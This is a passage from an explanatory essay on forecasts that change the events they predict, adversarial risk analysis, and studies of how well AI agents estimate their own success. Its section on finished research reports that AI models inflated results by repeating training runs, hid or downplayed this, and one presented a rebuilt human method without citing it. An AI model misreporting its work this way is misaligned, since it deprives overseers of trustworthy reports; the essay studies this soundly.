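C = { r(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here C′ is any part of the answer that a reader might act on, possibly none of it, and r(C′) is the chance of the event if they do. The set contains exactly the chances that could result from someone using the answer. Heitzig proves that such a set always exists, even when reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. If the forecast has no influence, the set contains one number, the ordinary forecast.

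Suppose the oracle must give a single range for the software release, and the manager acts on the midpoint of whatever range they have in mind. The chance is 70% with no forecast, and stating 70% lowers it to 55%, so the range must cover both numbers. If the manager acts on any part of the range from 55% to 70%, the true chance is between 55% and 62.5%, which is still inside the range. The oracle therefore reports 55% to 70%, and the manager's use of that answer cannot make it wrong.

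The answer can be less helpful when several forecasts are self-fulfilling. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks whether her startup will succeed, and a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would come true if announced. With no forecast, the chance is 40%. The smallest set includes 10%, most of the values up to about 26%, and a few scattered values up to 40%, but neither 80% nor 90%, because the calculation starts from 40% and the reactions lead down from there to 10%. A second version of the rule also includes every self-fulfilling forecast, which gives a range from 10% to 90%.

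Someone must still choose between the two versions, although a developer can do this publicly in advance. The oracle must also estimate how people would react to every answer it might give, but we can observe only their reaction to the answer it gives. And a founder who reads "10% to 90%" still has to decide how hard to work and how much money to raise. The rule prevents the oracle from choosing among the self-fulfilling forecasts but leaves that choice to her and her investors, who may have no better basis for making it.

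## The case for modelling the opponent's response

The founder's investors may react to a forecast of her success, but they don't want her to fail. A rival or an attacker often gains when an agent's plan fails, so it has a reason to learn how the agent behaves and work against it. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its terms, a plan's success rate depends on both sides' strategies, so the old rate may no longer apply if either side changes its strategy.

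The purchasing agent's 68% for bids on "weak" readings and its 50% for bidding every day both date from a time when the rival took no notice. A company that meets a competing bid every morning may start to prepare for it, perhaps by keeping spare staff. Suppose it is then weak on only 30% of days instead of half. The agent wins

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%

of its bids. With the same costs and winnings as before, the average bid now loses £200, whereas at 50% it gained £1,000.

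| Agent's strategy | Win rate if the rival takes no notice | Win rate if the rival prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Bid only on "weak" readings | 68% | 58% |
| Bid every day | 50% | 38% |

The 58% assumes that the reading is still right 80% of the time. The agent's record covers only the 68% case.

Causal and evidential decision theorists can both accept the 38% estimate. If bidding every day leads the rival to prepare, that preparation is an effect of the policy, and a causal estimate should include it. The 50% estimate was correct, but only for a bid the rival does not expect. Game theory adds a way to predict the rival's preparation from what it wants and what it can observe.

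### Whether attackers are like earthquakes

Risk analysts have argued over how to forecast terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method that originated in the study of nuclear reactor accidents. The analyst multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and then by the harm it would do.

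Ezell and colleagues defended this use of probability in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that there is "no fundamental difference" between conditioning on that knowledge for terrorism and for natural hazards. For example, an analyst can assign a probability to an earthquake without being able to see inside the fault.

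Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can learn what the analysis predicts and respond to it. They imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard, so he carries out the third. Whatever order the experts choose, he will not carry out the attacks they rank as most likely.

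A less confident attacker might trust the experts and attempt whatever they rank as most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then predict his choice correctly, even a random one. But no ranking stays correct once an attacker who picks from the middle has seen it. The accuracy of the same ranking therefore depends on the attacker's decision rule.

The decision rule also affects the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to take any value between 0% and 100%. Against the same defences, an attacker who waits for a chance of at least 90% will succeed 95% of the time, while one who accepts any chance of at least 50% will succeed 75% of the time.

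### What the attacker can learn first

These rankings mislead only if the attacker knows about them, and a government can keep its analysis secret. Brown and Cox therefore give an example in which secrecy doesn't help. An attacker who cares only about succeeding can attempt plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance, but not both. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can guard one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts them to 200,000 at either target.

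On these figures he should choose B, so a standard analysis gives B a probability of 100% and recommends guarding it. But suppose he can find out beforehand whether B would work, perhaps by scouting the site. There is a 60% chance that he learns it would, and he then attacks B. Otherwise he tries A, which still has a 30% chance. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

- Guarding B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
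- Splitting the defence: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting the defence is now better, although the 30% and 60% chances were correct when the defender used them. The defender's mistake was to predict the attacker's choice from what both sides know today, because the attacker will choose using what he knows on the day.

Some research would not change the attacker's choice. If he could learn only that B's chance is 80% or 40%, and A's 35% or 25%, he would attack B whatever he found. The defender should then guard B, which would save 540,000 lives, rather than split the defence, which would save 480,000. The defender needs to know whether the attacker could learn anything that would change his mind, and intelligence about his present intentions may not reveal that.

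Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can check both plans and does not attack if neither would work. They conclude that the defender faces the lowest risk in this case, because the chance of an attack falls to 72%. But the chance of a successful attack rises. Without research, the attacker always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time. With research on both plans, he attacks only when he will succeed, so the chance of a successful attack is also 72%.

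### A record that points the wrong way

Even a large record of past attacks can mislead. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender can strengthen its protection against only one type of attack and consults the success rates so far.

| Attackers | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

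For both groups of attackers, type B succeeds about twice as often as type A. Type A looks about four times as dangerous overall because elite attackers nearly always chose it. The attackers' skill is a confounder, like the rival's strength in the bidding example, and only the attackers know who carried out which attack.

If the defender strengthens its protection against type A, the attackers may switch to type B. If all of them switched and succeeded at the same rates as before, their overall success rate would rise from 29% to about 49%. The old figures depend on how the attackers were split between the two types, and the new defence gives them a reason to change that split.

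### The defenders' answer

Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the chance of an attack. He also objected that "simple toy examples" do not show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answer in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim.

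They are right about the logic, but a counterexample does not show how often the standard method fails in practice. An attacker's private knowledge also does not rule out a useful forecast, because the defender can estimate the chance that the attacker has learned something, as a card player estimates what an opponent holds. A defender who did this in the two-target problem would get the right answer.

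The exchange also covered how to judge a forecasting system. Ezell cited a US military project that aimed to give early warning of political crises with 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation by O'Brien (2010), who found that simple models could come close to the project's targets by relying on whether a crisis was already under way. A model that used only this information would miss every start and end of a conflict. Forecasts based on the purchasing agent's record would likewise fail when the rival changed its behaviour.

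### Models of the attacker

A middle way is to keep the probabilities but derive them from a model of the attacker's decision. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that the Department of Homeland Security model terrorists as intelligent adversaries. It also discussed red-team exercises, in which people play the terrorists and try to win.

In the simplest attacker–defender model, the defender commits its resources first, expecting the attacker to see them and pick his best option. Suppose the attacker in the two-target problem can see the defences, can't do any research, and wants to kill as many people as possible. If the defender guards B, he attacks A, where he can expect to kill 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000 people. If the defender splits its budget, his best option is B, with 0.6 × 200,000 = 120,000 expected deaths, so splitting is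 much better against this attacker. Against an attacker who cares only about succeeding, guarding B would limit the expected deaths to 60,000.

Security agencies have used game-theoretic models to plan checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and to assign air marshals to flights. These plans can include randomness, so that someone who studies the schedule for weeks still cannot predict where the guards will be tomorrow. An AI agent could likewise choose a plan that would still work if its opponent knew the agent's strategy.

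Standard game theory usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that both sides know the rules and each other's aims, know that the other side knows them, and so on. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that drops this assumption. The defender considers the decision from the attacker's point of view and assigns probabilities to whatever it does not know about the attacker's aims or information.

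The table applies this to the original attacker, who wants only to succeed.

| Defence | Expected deaths if he can't check plan B | Expected deaths if he can |
|---|---|---|
| Guard B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split the defence | 120,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender gives a probability q that the attacker can check B, guarding B leads to 60,000 + 120,000q expected deaths and splitting leads to 120,000 + 24,000q. Splitting is better when q is above 62.5%. This is still a forecast conditional on what the defender knows, as Ezell and colleagues wanted, but it allows for what the attacker may find out.

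Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model an attacker's future information, but they doubt that a defender can always quantify q. When it can't, they recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the option with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. In this example, that means splitting the defence, because its worst case is 144,000 deaths rather than 180,000. But if the attacker can't check B, splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding B.

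### Rivals who also chose to compete

A rival can make a forecast wrong without reacting to the agent, because companies that decide to compete are not a random sample. Suppose the purchasing agent's company is better than 70% of the suppliers in its trade, and four rivals bid against it. If the rivals were drawn at random from the trade, the company would have a 0.7⁴, or 24%, chance of being the best of the five. But if only suppliers in the top half bid, the company is better than 40% of its likely rivals, and the chance falls to 0.4⁴, or about 3%.

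*Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) reports an experiment on this mistake. In each round, players received $10 and learned whether a market had room for two, four, six or eight successful entrants. They then decided simultaneously whether to enter. The top-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and the other entrants lost their $10. Players who stayed out kept their $10.

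Ranks were random in 12 of the rounds. In another 12, they depended on skill at puzzles or on a quiz about sports and current events. Players did not learn their ranks until the end. In four of the eight sessions, players had volunteered after hearing that their pay would depend on their skill.

With random ranks, the entrants together made an average profit of $16.87 a round. When ranks depended on skill, more people entered, and together they lost $1.56. The difference was largest among those who had volunteered knowing that skill would count. Together they made $13.96 with random ranks and lost $13.13 when ranks depended on skill. Each surplus entrant costs the group $10, so that loss implies about six more entrants than the market had room for.

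Camerer and Lovallo paid the players to forecast the number of entrants, and concluded from the forecasts that the main cause was overconfidence, not misjudgment of how crowded the market would be. Players expected to make money in rounds when they expected other entrants to lose it. Camerer and Lovallo called the volunteers' mistake reference group neglect, the failure to see that rivals also entered because they thought themselves good. It is a reference class error because the players compared themselves with people in general rather than with the people who had turned up to compete.

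### Later experiments

Six of the eight original sessions included only men. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2018) repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women and did not find the same pattern. The table gives the entrants' average combined profit per round in both experiments.

| Players | 1999, random ranks | 1999, skill ranks | New Zealand, random ranks | New Zealand, skill ranks |
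|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told in advance that skill would count | $19.79 | $10.83 | $25.21 | $23.75 |
| Told in advance | $13.96 | −$13.13 | $33.33 | $28.54 |
| All | $16.87 | −$1.56 | $29.27 | $26.15 |

The overall difference in New Zealand was small enough to be chance, though there was weak evidence of an effect in the six sessions that were easiest to compare. Among the players told that skill would count, men entered 48% of the time and women 27%. The women did worse on the sports quiz, so their caution was reasonable. Danková and Servátka ran a second experiment, with an addition task, for the 2019 version of the paper and again found no sign that overconfidence increased entry. They suggest that the original result does not hold for groups that include both sexes, but the country, the decade and some details of the procedure also differed.

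The difficulty of the task matters too. Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, then let them choose which to compete on. A player's chance of a prize depended on their rank among those who chose the same quiz. The easy quiz attracted 107 people, 74 of whom could have expected to win more money on the hard one. An entry was worth $2.52 on average in the easy contest and $5.09 in the hard one.

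People know less about others than about themselves, so they guess closer to the middle when estimating others' scores. After an easy quiz, they underestimate their own score but underestimate everyone else's by more, and conclude that they are above average. After a hard quiz the errors reverse, and most people think they are below average. Too many people therefore enter easy contests and too few enter hard ones. Those who do enter a hard contest may still be overconfident, because people who rate themselves highly are more likely to enter.

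Thinking about the competition did not help. In a second experiment, Cain and colleagues asked half the players to estimate other people's scores and choices before choosing a quiz themselves. About 65% of them chose the easy quiz, compared with 64% of the rest. In the first experiment, most players entered the easy contest even though they correctly expected it to be more crowded.

Schüßler (2018), in *The Influence of Overconfidence and Competition Neglect on Entry into Competition*, separated two causes of the same behaviour. People may misjudge their own ability, or they may judge it correctly but forget that their opponents are a selected group. She told some participants that they would face anyone in the experiment, and others that they would face only people who had also chosen to compete. She also gave some participants detailed feedback on how they and others had performed.

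After the feedback, participants had more accurate beliefs about performance but still disregarded who their opponents would be. This is more direct evidence of reference group neglect than the 1999 experiment, in which the volunteers could also have been more overconfident to begin with. An agent that has only learned how good it is could make the same mistake, because it also needs to know who else enters the contests it enters.

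### When the model of the opponent is wrong

The accuracy of a forecast based on an opponent's response depends on the accuracy of the model of the opponent. In the two-target problem, the best defence changed when the attacker wanted deaths instead of success, and changed again when he could scout the site. A defender may have little evidence about what the attacker wants or whether he can scout. An agent that starts from past cases can at least check its estimate against a record, whereas the opponent's response may have no precedent.

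Many game-theoretic forecasts also assume an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In Camerer and Lovallo's game with random ranks, players who want the highest expected winnings should keep entering until there are four or five more entrants than places, which leaves a combined profit of $10 or less. The New Zealand players entered less often, perhaps because they disliked the risk, and made a combined $29.27 a round, or about $5 per entrant. A newcomer who relied on the equilibrium would have expected to gain almost nothing and might have stayed out of a profitable market.

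Cain and colleagues found a similar failure. They offered $90 for one quiz and $45 for the other, and expected about two thirds of players to choose the one with the larger prize, which would make the two contests equally attractive. When the hard quiz had the larger prize, only 36% chose it. A player who assumed the others were rational would have expected the hard quiz to be crowded and missed the better contest.

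The purchasing agent can lose money by overestimating its rival as well as by underestimating it. If the rival never notices the daily bids, an agent that expects to win only 38% of them will stop bidding and give up an average of £1,000 a day. If the agent can't tell whether the rival has prepared, it should weigh the two cases by how likely each is. Bidding every day is then profitable on average unless the agent is more than 83% sure that the rival has prepared. The agent would need the results of more than 100 bids to tell with reasonable confidence, and by then the rival may have changed its strategy again.

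## How well AI agents estimate their own success

The purchasing agent is hypothetical, but since late 2025 researchers have asked real agents to estimate their chances of success and compared their answers with the results. Most of these tests use programming tasks, in which no rival adapts to the agent and nobody acts on its forecast. Such tasks test only the agent's inside view, which is its ability to judge from the details of a task whether it will succeed.

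An agent's base rate, the share of such tasks it completes, is a baseline for judging its estimates. If the estimates score worse than using the base rate for every task, the agent would have forecast better by ignoring the details of each task.

### Before, during and after a programming task

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of changes to real software projects. The average task involves 107 lines of code in about four files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. For each model, a separate agent running on that model estimated the chance of success.

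Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the task and the code but not run or change anything. During the work, it read the record of the attempt so far after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, the proposed change to the code. In a variant of this review, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | After looking for bugs |
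|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate was too high, and most individual errors were also overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

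These agents were barely more optimistic about the tasks they solved than about the tasks they failed. A larger difference could have made their estimates useful even if they were too high overall. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of estimate, with 95% confidence intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| Model | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
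| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Nearly all the intervals include 0.5, the score expected by chance. All three models scored slightly higher when estimating before the work than after it, even though they had less information, but with 100 tasks the differences could easily be luck. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident. On a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name of a setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a patch that looked sound, but the patch failed.

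The agents became less confident as they worked. GPT's average estimate fell from 67% at the first checkpoint to 47% at the last, Gemini's from 87% to 67%, and Claude's from 58% to 17%, which is below its true success rate. The averages for successes and failures stayed within five points of each other, and Claude lost slightly more confidence on the tasks it solved, so the decline is little evidence that the agents noticed when an attempt was going wrong. Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

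Favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the optimism. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were each overconfident about the other's patches as well as their own. Both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

### Telling the agent to look for bugs

The bug-finding prompt reduced overconfidence in all three models but cost about twice as much per task ($0.52 compared with $0.23). In one case, a patch that added a missing field to a library catalogue's search settings failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, while the reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would still drop the field and gave it 25%.

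However, an agent's average estimate can fall either because it finds real faults in bad patches or because it becomes more pessimistic about all patches. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so the prompt improved its calibration without helping it tell good patches from bad. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successful patches and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16, though neither difference is statistically significant.

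Platt scaling improved GPT's calibration more than the bug-finding prompt did. The method uses known outcomes to fit a curve that converts stated probabilities into success rates. Kaddour and colleagues measured calibration by the average gap between stated and actual rates among similar forecasts. The gap was 0.42 for ordinary reviews, 0.30 with the bug-finding prompt and 0.01 after Platt scaling. One hundred tasks are few to fit and test a curve on, but the result makes sense because GPT's estimates hardly distinguished successes from failures. A well-fitted curve therefore replaces nearly all of these inside-view estimates with something close to the base rate of 35%.

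Agreement between models was not a good reason for confidence either. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, counting estimates above 50% as predictions of success and those below as predictions of failure. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Gemini expected to succeed almost every time, so nearly all the shared predictions must have been of success. When the models reviewed finished patches with the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

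### When failure costs money

A bad estimate matters most when an agent acts on it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested both the estimates and the decisions that followed.

The first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated how likely they were to solve each one, and attempted it separately. The prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. The models answered without hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance. Larger and newer Llama and GPT models did no better than smaller and older ones, while successive Claude models became less overconfident and better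 at telling which tasks they could solve.

In the next experiment, each model was offered nine contracts in a row, and it stated its chance of success on each before accepting or declining. An accepted contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code, and the model saw its result before the next offer. Barkan and colleagues drew on 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and used each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks once. The chance of success was therefore 50% on every contract, regardless of earlier results. A model would break even on average if it accepted every contract, and also if it declined every one. If it accepted only the solvable tasks, it would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

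This design avoids a problem with the purchasing agent, which is that nobody can check its estimates for bids it never makes. The researchers already knew which tasks the models could solve, so they could also score the estimates for contracts the models declined.

Even on the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was above 50%. Most models lowered their estimates only a little, although the prompt told them to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat, but by the fifth contract it accepted only about half of the offers, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnets.

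Part of the remaining optimism may be a reference class error. A model received results only for the contracts it accepted. Suppose it can solve half the tasks it is offered, and it accepts 60% of those and 40% of the rest. It then succeeds on 60% of its accepted contracts, and if it uses that figure to forecast success on the next offer, the forecast will be ten points too high. This error can't explain optimism in a model that accepts nearly everything, because about half the results it receives are failures.

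### Sensible decisions from bad estimates

Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. They grouped each model's decisions by its profit so far and looked for a cut-off probability above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them. Such cut-offs accounted for most of every model's decisions.

The cut-offs also indicate how heavily a model weighs losses against gains. Suppose a model with no profit so far is indifferent between accepting and declining a contract when it estimates a 60% chance of success. A 60% chance of gaining a dollar then balances a 40% chance of losing one, so the model weighs the loss 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as heavily as the gain. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which is why a small drop in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates led it to turn down so many contracts.

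The test of rationality is fairly weak, because a model that accepts almost everything will automatically fit a low cut-off. Barkan and colleagues also checked that each model preferred more profit to less, but their formula guarantees this for any cut-off between 0% and 100%. The results do show that the models acted on the numbers they stated, which suggests that the fault lies in their estimates. If a contract gains $1 on success and loses $1 on failure, a model that puts its chance of success at 80% expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 60 cents, so accepting is reasonable by its own figures, but the expected gain is zero if the true chance is 50%.

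### Estimates after every step

Barkan and colleagues' last experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier relative of SWE-bench Pro. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls on each task, such as running a command, and estimated their chance of success again after each call. All were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less so as it worked. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made them better at telling successes from failures. Their confidence then rose slowly on the tasks they failed as well, and this improvement disappeared. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

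Claude's confidence therefore rose during the work in Barkan and colleagues' study and fell in Kaddour and colleagues'. The studies used different models, tasks and questions. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to read a partial record and consider whether it contained signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls may depend more on who is asked, and how, than on how the work is going.

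### What quoting the base rate would have scored

An agent that always gives its base rate of success, p, as its estimate has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). The table compares this with the best score each model in Kaddour and colleagues' study achieved by any method, including combining its estimates from before and after the work.

| Model | Best score from its own estimates | Always stating 50% | Always stating the base rate |
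|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.228 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.172 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.197 |

Lower scores are better, so the base rate is easily the best forecast. Even answering 50% every time would have scored better than every method for every model.

The inside view still has some value. GPT's estimates before the work had an AUROC of 0.62, which suggests that its ranking of tasks contained a little information even though the level was wrong. Kahneman and Tversky's correction for the editor's sales forecast shows how to use that information. AUROC is the same kind of figure as the editor's 80%, so the corrected forecast should keep 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 24% of the estimate's distance from GPT's average. If GPT's estimate for one task is 90%, which is 20 points above its usual 70%, the corrected forecast is 35% + 0.24 × 20 points, or about 40%.

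The gain from recalibration would be small. If GPT's estimates for successes and failures followed two normal distributions with the same spread, a perfectly recalibrated forecast with an AUROC of 0.62 would score about 0.218, compared with 0.228 for the base rate alone. The confidence interval is also consistent with no gain.

The contracts provide better evidence that the inside view adds useful information. An agent that always quoted the true base rate of 50% would score 0.25 and earn nothing, since it would have no reason to prefer one contract to another. The Claude Sonnet models made money, which they could do consistently only by choosing the right contracts. Their ability to tell good contracts from bad ones improved only slightly over the nine contracts, so they had most of it from the start, but they benefited little from it until they learned to be more selective.

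### What an agent needs to know to quote its base rate

The exact base rates in these comparisons became known only after the models had attempted the tasks, but an agent can often estimate them closely beforehand. According to Kaddour and colleagues, leading models solved between 23% and 44% of SWE-bench Pro. An agent that knew only this range and always stated its midpoint, 33.5%, would have scored 0.228 on GPT's results, 0.185 on Gemini's and 0.201 on Claude's, far better than the models' own estimates.

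To do this, the agent must recognise what kind of task it has and find success rates for a model like itself. A published score can also mislead. In the contract experiment, a model that quoted its usual success rate on short Python tasks would have used the wrong class, because the researchers had removed every task that some models solved and others failed. The model could have learned the 50% rate only from the results of earlier contracts.

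Many agents may be unable to tell which model's record to look up. In quick experiments for *LLMs don’t know who they are*, Variengien (2026) found that leading models can identify which company's model family they belong to, but not their version or size unless the developer's instructions tell them. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own general capability. When Variengien let models search the web and test themselves with code, their answers barely changed. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and guessing that they were a model released after that date. A developer who keeps records can solve this problem by giving the agent its success rate.

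### Tests of newer models

Newer models have replaced all the models in the two studies. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) is the closest repeat of Barkan and colleagues' first experiment. It tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, on tasks that require typing commands into a terminal. Each model gave five estimates of its chance of success before starting a task and made up to 32 attempts at it, so its average estimate can be compared with a fairly precise success rate.

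GLM-5.2, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B all overestimated their chances of success. On a set of 100 tasks, their estimates were too high by an average of 13, 22 and 38 percentage points, respectively. On a harder set of 89 tasks, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points because the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell. For one task about a web connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never did. The estimate was roughly right only for GLM-5.2, as if both models had judged the task without considering their own ability.

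GLM-5.2's Brier score on the first set was 0.21. It solved 72.8% of those tasks, so predicting a 72.8% chance of success on every task would have scored slightly better, at 0.198. Its estimates were still much better than those of the 2025 models. The small models scored 0.30 and 0.40, while predicting their base rates would have scored about 0.25 and 0.24.

Some of the latest models instead underrate their own work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mainly studies how agents estimate and control their running time, but it also asked agents to grade their finished work. The agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, and hidden tests determined the true score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and their grades were only weakly related to their true scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving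 grades in the mid-90s to work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than ten points, and gave itself 86% for each of two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

A model can be more modest about its work without judging it more accurately. Opus 5 scored about 97% in these experiments, so stating 97% every time would probably have been more accurate than its own estimates. It was also badly wrong when it failed. On one large program, Opus 5 and Sol both recognised that their work had gone poorly and estimated their scores at about 70%, but the true scores were 7% and 14.5%. The shift from overestimation to underestimation may have happened because models' self-assessments stayed in much the same range while their ability rose above it.

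Watching the work unfold seems to help more in some settings than it did for programming. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models control a simulated person doing household tasks, and secretly made some actions fail or undid earlier progress. The models' forecasts of the final result became more accurate as the work went on, but the models increasingly overestimated how much they had already done. They often reported progress when nothing had changed and failed to notice when they had lost progress.

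Small models without special training may predict their own success less accurately than a simple count of the steps taken so far. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* compared repeated attempts at the same task in a text-based household game. The agents' own estimates distinguished successful attempts from failed ones with an AUROC of about 0.65, while a forecast based only on the step count scored between 0.68 and 0.75. A model may contain information about its chances that its stated estimate doesn't reflect. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success better from the internal activity of small models than from their outputs. Training can also teach agents to forecast their failures.

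Models do much better at judging single answers. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses questions instead of agent tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% correctly. Its Brier score was 0.103, where lower is better, and it would have scored 0.182 by always stating 76%. Most of the other models tested also did better than their equivalent baselines. Language models can therefore give informative probabilities, and their difficulty with agent tasks seems to lie in forecasting a long series of actions.

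Newer models may also learn more from their failures than those in the contract experiment did. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. But this measures playing skill, and a model can play better without getting better at predicting whether it will win.

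### Reports of finished research

An agent's report on its finished work is also a kind of self-estimate, since readers use it to judge whether the result will hold up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new method for training language models. Epoch compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

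On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. Epoch put the figure at 15% after accounting for the method's much slower training and excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Yet both write-ups implied success, describing the methods at length and barely acknowledging the earlier work the methods built on.

Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. This is the optimizer's curse again, with repeated runs in place of competing plans, and readers can correct for it only if they know how many runs there were. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol did not mention them.

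The records show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, an agent can give an inflated report without having misjudged its chances, so better calibration alone would not prevent such reports.

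Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method, but its write-up did not mention the source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several poor results. It then presented another change as its main contribution, although that change accounted for little of its score. Epoch's researchers had to check each result themselves.

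## Which past cases AI agents draw on

Many plans succeed only if they finish by a deadline or within a budget, so an agent that misjudges how long its work takes will also misjudge its chances of success. Most writing about how long tasks take is about people, and an agent that relies on it compares itself with much slower workers.

### Estimates of running time

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave four models 68 short tasks, such as fixing a bug, summarising a document or writing a haiku. Each model estimated how many seconds it would need and then did the task. GPT-5's estimate was typically 6.1 times the true duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically guessed 0.55 and 0.78 times the true duration, and their guesses did not correlate significantly with the real times.

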